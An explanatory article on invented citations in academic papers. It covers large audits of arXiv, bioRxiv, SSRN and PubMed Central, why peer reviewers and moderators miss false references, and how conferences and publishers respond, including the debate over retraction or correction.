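False references are often easy to find once someone looks for them. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a librarian who became suspicious of an article on bowel surgery, searched for all 14 of its references and found that 12 didn't exist. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a tool that looks up references flagged 94 of GPTZero's 100 false ones, mainly because the authors didn't match. The test included no correct references, so it doesn't measure how often the tool would flag those by mistake.

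In Fang and colleagues' survey, 87.7% of reviewers named time as an obstacle to checking citations. The average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, cited about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. At one minute per search, checking 80 references would take a reviewer 80 minutes. Difficult cases take much longer. Xu and colleagues, who tested 13 models' references in *GhostCite*, also audited published papers. Their 16-person team needed about a month to review 2,530 references that software had flagged.

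Reviewers can instead check a few references, but this seldom catches a single invention. Suppose that one of a paper's 50 references is invented and a reviewer checks five at random. The chance of finding it is 5/50, or 10%. If three reviewers each check five independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

By contrast, if 18 of 30 references are invented, one reviewer who checks five at random has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks therefore catch most papers with many inventions but often miss papers with only one or two. Reviewers also don't choose references at random. Fang and colleagues' interviewees concentrated on works central to a paper's argument, so they would be less likely to find an invention in the background section.

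### Who is supposed to check

Of the 94 researchers who answered Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, 3.2% named reviewers and 2.1% named publishers. But 41.5% admitted copying BibTeX references without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 76.7% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a false one in a submission. The survey covered reviewers' self-reported habits and didn't test whether they can detect invented references. Xu and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate how careful they are, so reviewers may check even less than they reported.

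Conferences rarely tell reviewers to look up references. Fang and colleagues examined the 2026 instructions of six conferences, and only ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged reviewers to look up citations. Of the 188 survey participants who had consulted such instructions, 95 said the instructions didn't mention citation checks, and only 14 had seen detailed guidance. Reviewers who were more aware of the guidelines reported checking more, but this correlation doesn't prove that better instructions would change their behaviour.

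NeurIPS may have been an exception. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) discusses the conference's statement that it had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. But an instruction to report false references doesn't require reviewers to search for every reference, and they can follow it without searching for any.

Reviewers' requests also suggest that whether a cited source exists isn't their main concern. When Fang and colleagues asked reviewers what tools they wanted, 72 of the 203 participants mentioned help finding the relevant passage in a cited source, while only 15 mentioned a check that the source exists.

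### Estimating how many inventions get through

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a collection of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

They searched for each title as follows:

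1. Software looked for the title in a combined index from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that didn't seem to be academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. It looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. References that still had no match counted as unmatched.

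An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, attributed 78.5% of 939 unmatched references to errors in reading or formatting the text.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before language models became widespread as a baseline. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, when it reflected gaps in databases, formatting problems and ordinary mistakes. They treated the later rise above this level as an estimate of invented references. In simplified form,

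estimated inventions = (current unmatched rate − baseline rate) × number of references.

In a hypothetical set of one million references, 14,000 (1.4%) are unmatched. At the baseline rate of 1.0%, about 10,000 would be unmatched even without language models, so the estimate is 4,000 inventions. The method can't show which 4,000 these are, and an unmatched reference picked at random would have about a 29% chance of being invented.

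The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | References examined | Estimated share invented | Estimated inventions that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The figure for PubMed Central, which makes up almost two-thirds of the monthly total, appears to be scaled up from the sample to the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December.

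They consider this a conservative estimate because they checked only titles and accepted small differences in wording. The Google Scholar search could also miss inventions that enough authors had copied, because they counted a title as valid if several papers had consistently cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' references. A reviewer who searches for such a title may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm it.

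The estimate could be too high if something else raised the unmatched rate after 2022, such as authors citing more works that databases don't cover. Language models are still the most likely main cause. The arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have higher estimated rates of invention (a correlation of 0.441).

### A few inventions in many papers

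Zhao and colleagues found that the rise in unmatched references came mainly from papers with a small share of them, which is evidence against a few careless authors producing most of the inventions. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Spot checks are worst at detecting inventions spread this thinly.

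The names in invented references may also help them get past reviewers. Authors named in references estimated to be invented were 22.2% less likely to match a real author's profile, but those who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. The real people named in invented references therefore tend to be prolific, and reviewers in the field may recognise them.

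Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references, possibly because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

### Moderation and publication

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected ones and estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation. By August 2025, the rate of invention in rejected papers was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators probably rejected many of these papers for other faults, so the 21.2% that didn't pass shouldn't count as references that moderators detected.

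The researchers also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and traced them to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in these preprints remained in the published versions. This is the closest evidence about peer review, although it doesn't measure how often reviewers notice an invention. Reviewers may have noticed some that authors didn't remove, and authors may have removed others unprompted.

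The figure also leaves out papers that journals rejected. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the head of Grounded AI, which sells a citation checker to publishers, says the tool flags about ten times as many possible problems in submissions as in published work. That would suggest that publishers stop many of them. Both findings can be true if publishers reject many papers with false references but rarely remove such references from the papers they accept.

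A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented citations. Zhao and colleagues found that in PubMed Central, the rate was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, with no consistent trend among the journals in between.

### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported a similar rise in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to mid-February.

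Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they labelled individual references. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier, such as its DOI, and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as invented if none contained it. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it counted as invented was flagged wrongly.

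In both audits, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but the totals differ widely. A rate of 0.27%, with about 51 references per paper, implies almost 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's reliance on identifiers, since invented references often have no identifier that leads to a record. Zhao and colleagues' broader search could also have counted more real works as inventions because databases lack them.

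Badalova and Mayr point out that neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers.

### Why counts for the same conference differ

GPTZero's 53 papers make up 1.1% of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it scanned. Only about half of the 53 had two or more false references, which is about 0.5% of all the papers scanned. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their software, RefChecker, on papers from the same conference and found at least two likely inventions in about 5% of them.

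There are three likely reasons for this:

- **Definition.** RefChecker counts real works with a substantially wrong author list as well as works that don't exist. GPTZero's list includes some such references too, but it isn't clear that both teams used the same threshold.
- **Selection.** GPTZero wrote that it had found "100s" of false references but published only 100 confirmed ones. Its list is a minimum, not a full count.
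- **Confirmation.** People at GPTZero checked each reference on the list. RefChecker reports likely cases after an automatic web search, so some may be false alarms.

Nobody has compared the two sets of results reference by reference, so the contribution of each reason is unknown.

Other audits give figures between these two. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 affected papers at language-processing conferences. The Nature investigation by Naddaf and Quill covered more than 4,000 publications, but reporters checked only the 100 that Grounded AI's software ranked most suspicious.

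| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | A computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Language processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |

Some of these references are human mistakes. Xu and colleagues found in their audit that an average of 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024 already contained an invalid reference. They also found the same wrong title for one well-known paper, AugMix, in 16 papers, which suggests that authors had copied it from one another.

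### Peer review and code review

Code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a product, has a similar weakness. A plausible package name gives the reviewer little reason to search the registry. But someone usually runs the code, and a failed install or test then exposes many of the invented names the reviewer missed.

Running the code can miss an invented name, because tests may never reach the line that contains the mistake and an install succeeds if a slopsquatter has registered the name. Reviewers therefore need to look up an unfamiliar package before anyone installs it.

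This comparison is based on how software works rather than on an experiment with code reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they notice invented names more often than peer reviewers notice invented papers.

A false reference doesn't stop a paper's argument from making sense, so nothing automatically alerts the reader to it. A submission system could catch false references by looking up every one. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per paper in one scan of a whole conference.

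### What conferences, arXiv and publishers do

ICLR introduced such a check for its 2026 conference. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. These appeared in about 1,000 submissions. The organisers rejected submissions with confirmed inventions but didn't disclose how many. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that ICLR also reported a significant rate of false alarms, so the manual check was necessary.

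Shmatko and colleagues report that NeurIPS's policy makes hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. But in response to their findings, NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that false references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check text from a language model, writes the librarian Aaron Tay. Examples include hallucinated references and a chatbot's comments left in the paper. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it. The policy makes authors responsible for checking, but it can deter carelessness only if someone finds the false references.

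Publishers told Naddaf and Quill that they respond in different ways to false references in submissions:

- Springer Nature withdraws the submission.
- Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions aren't affected and there are no signs of wider misconduct.
- Wiley may ask the author about minor issues.

Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references. She uses plagiarism software to find unusual references, checks them by hand and doesn't let authors resubmit.

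### Retraction or correction

There is less agreement about published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, they reasoned that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make others more careful.

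David Resnik, who studies research integrity, thinks the choice between retracting and correcting a paper should depend on how far the invented reference supports the paper's results. Topaz agrees. He favours retraction when invented references are central to the conclusions, and cites a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be invented. He considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references. About 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two invented references.

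The disagreement is partly about what a false reference proves. A correction is enough if only the citation is wrong, but if the authors didn't check their work, the parts of the paper that readers can't easily verify are also in doubt. A single false reference is reasonable evidence of carelessness with citations, but weak evidence that the experiments or data are wrong. It casts more doubt on the findings of a literature review, because the cited works are the evidence. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini therefore propose treating false references as research misconduct when they serve as data that directly support a paper's conclusions.

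PLOS, an open-access publisher, doesn't automatically classify false references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to assess. But a journal can correct or retract a paper without proving intent.

Retracting every affected paper would also be a very large task. Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain invalid references, if the rate in their sample holds across the literature. Automated checks raise false alarms, so someone would have to confirm each case before a journal acted.

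Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had not corrected 98.4% of the papers his team flagged for false references, and that "most people assume someone is checking". Many publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit. They can correct a false reference fairly quickly when someone reports it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he didn't recognise. He reported it in January 2026, and in March the journal replaced it with a reference to his real preprint.
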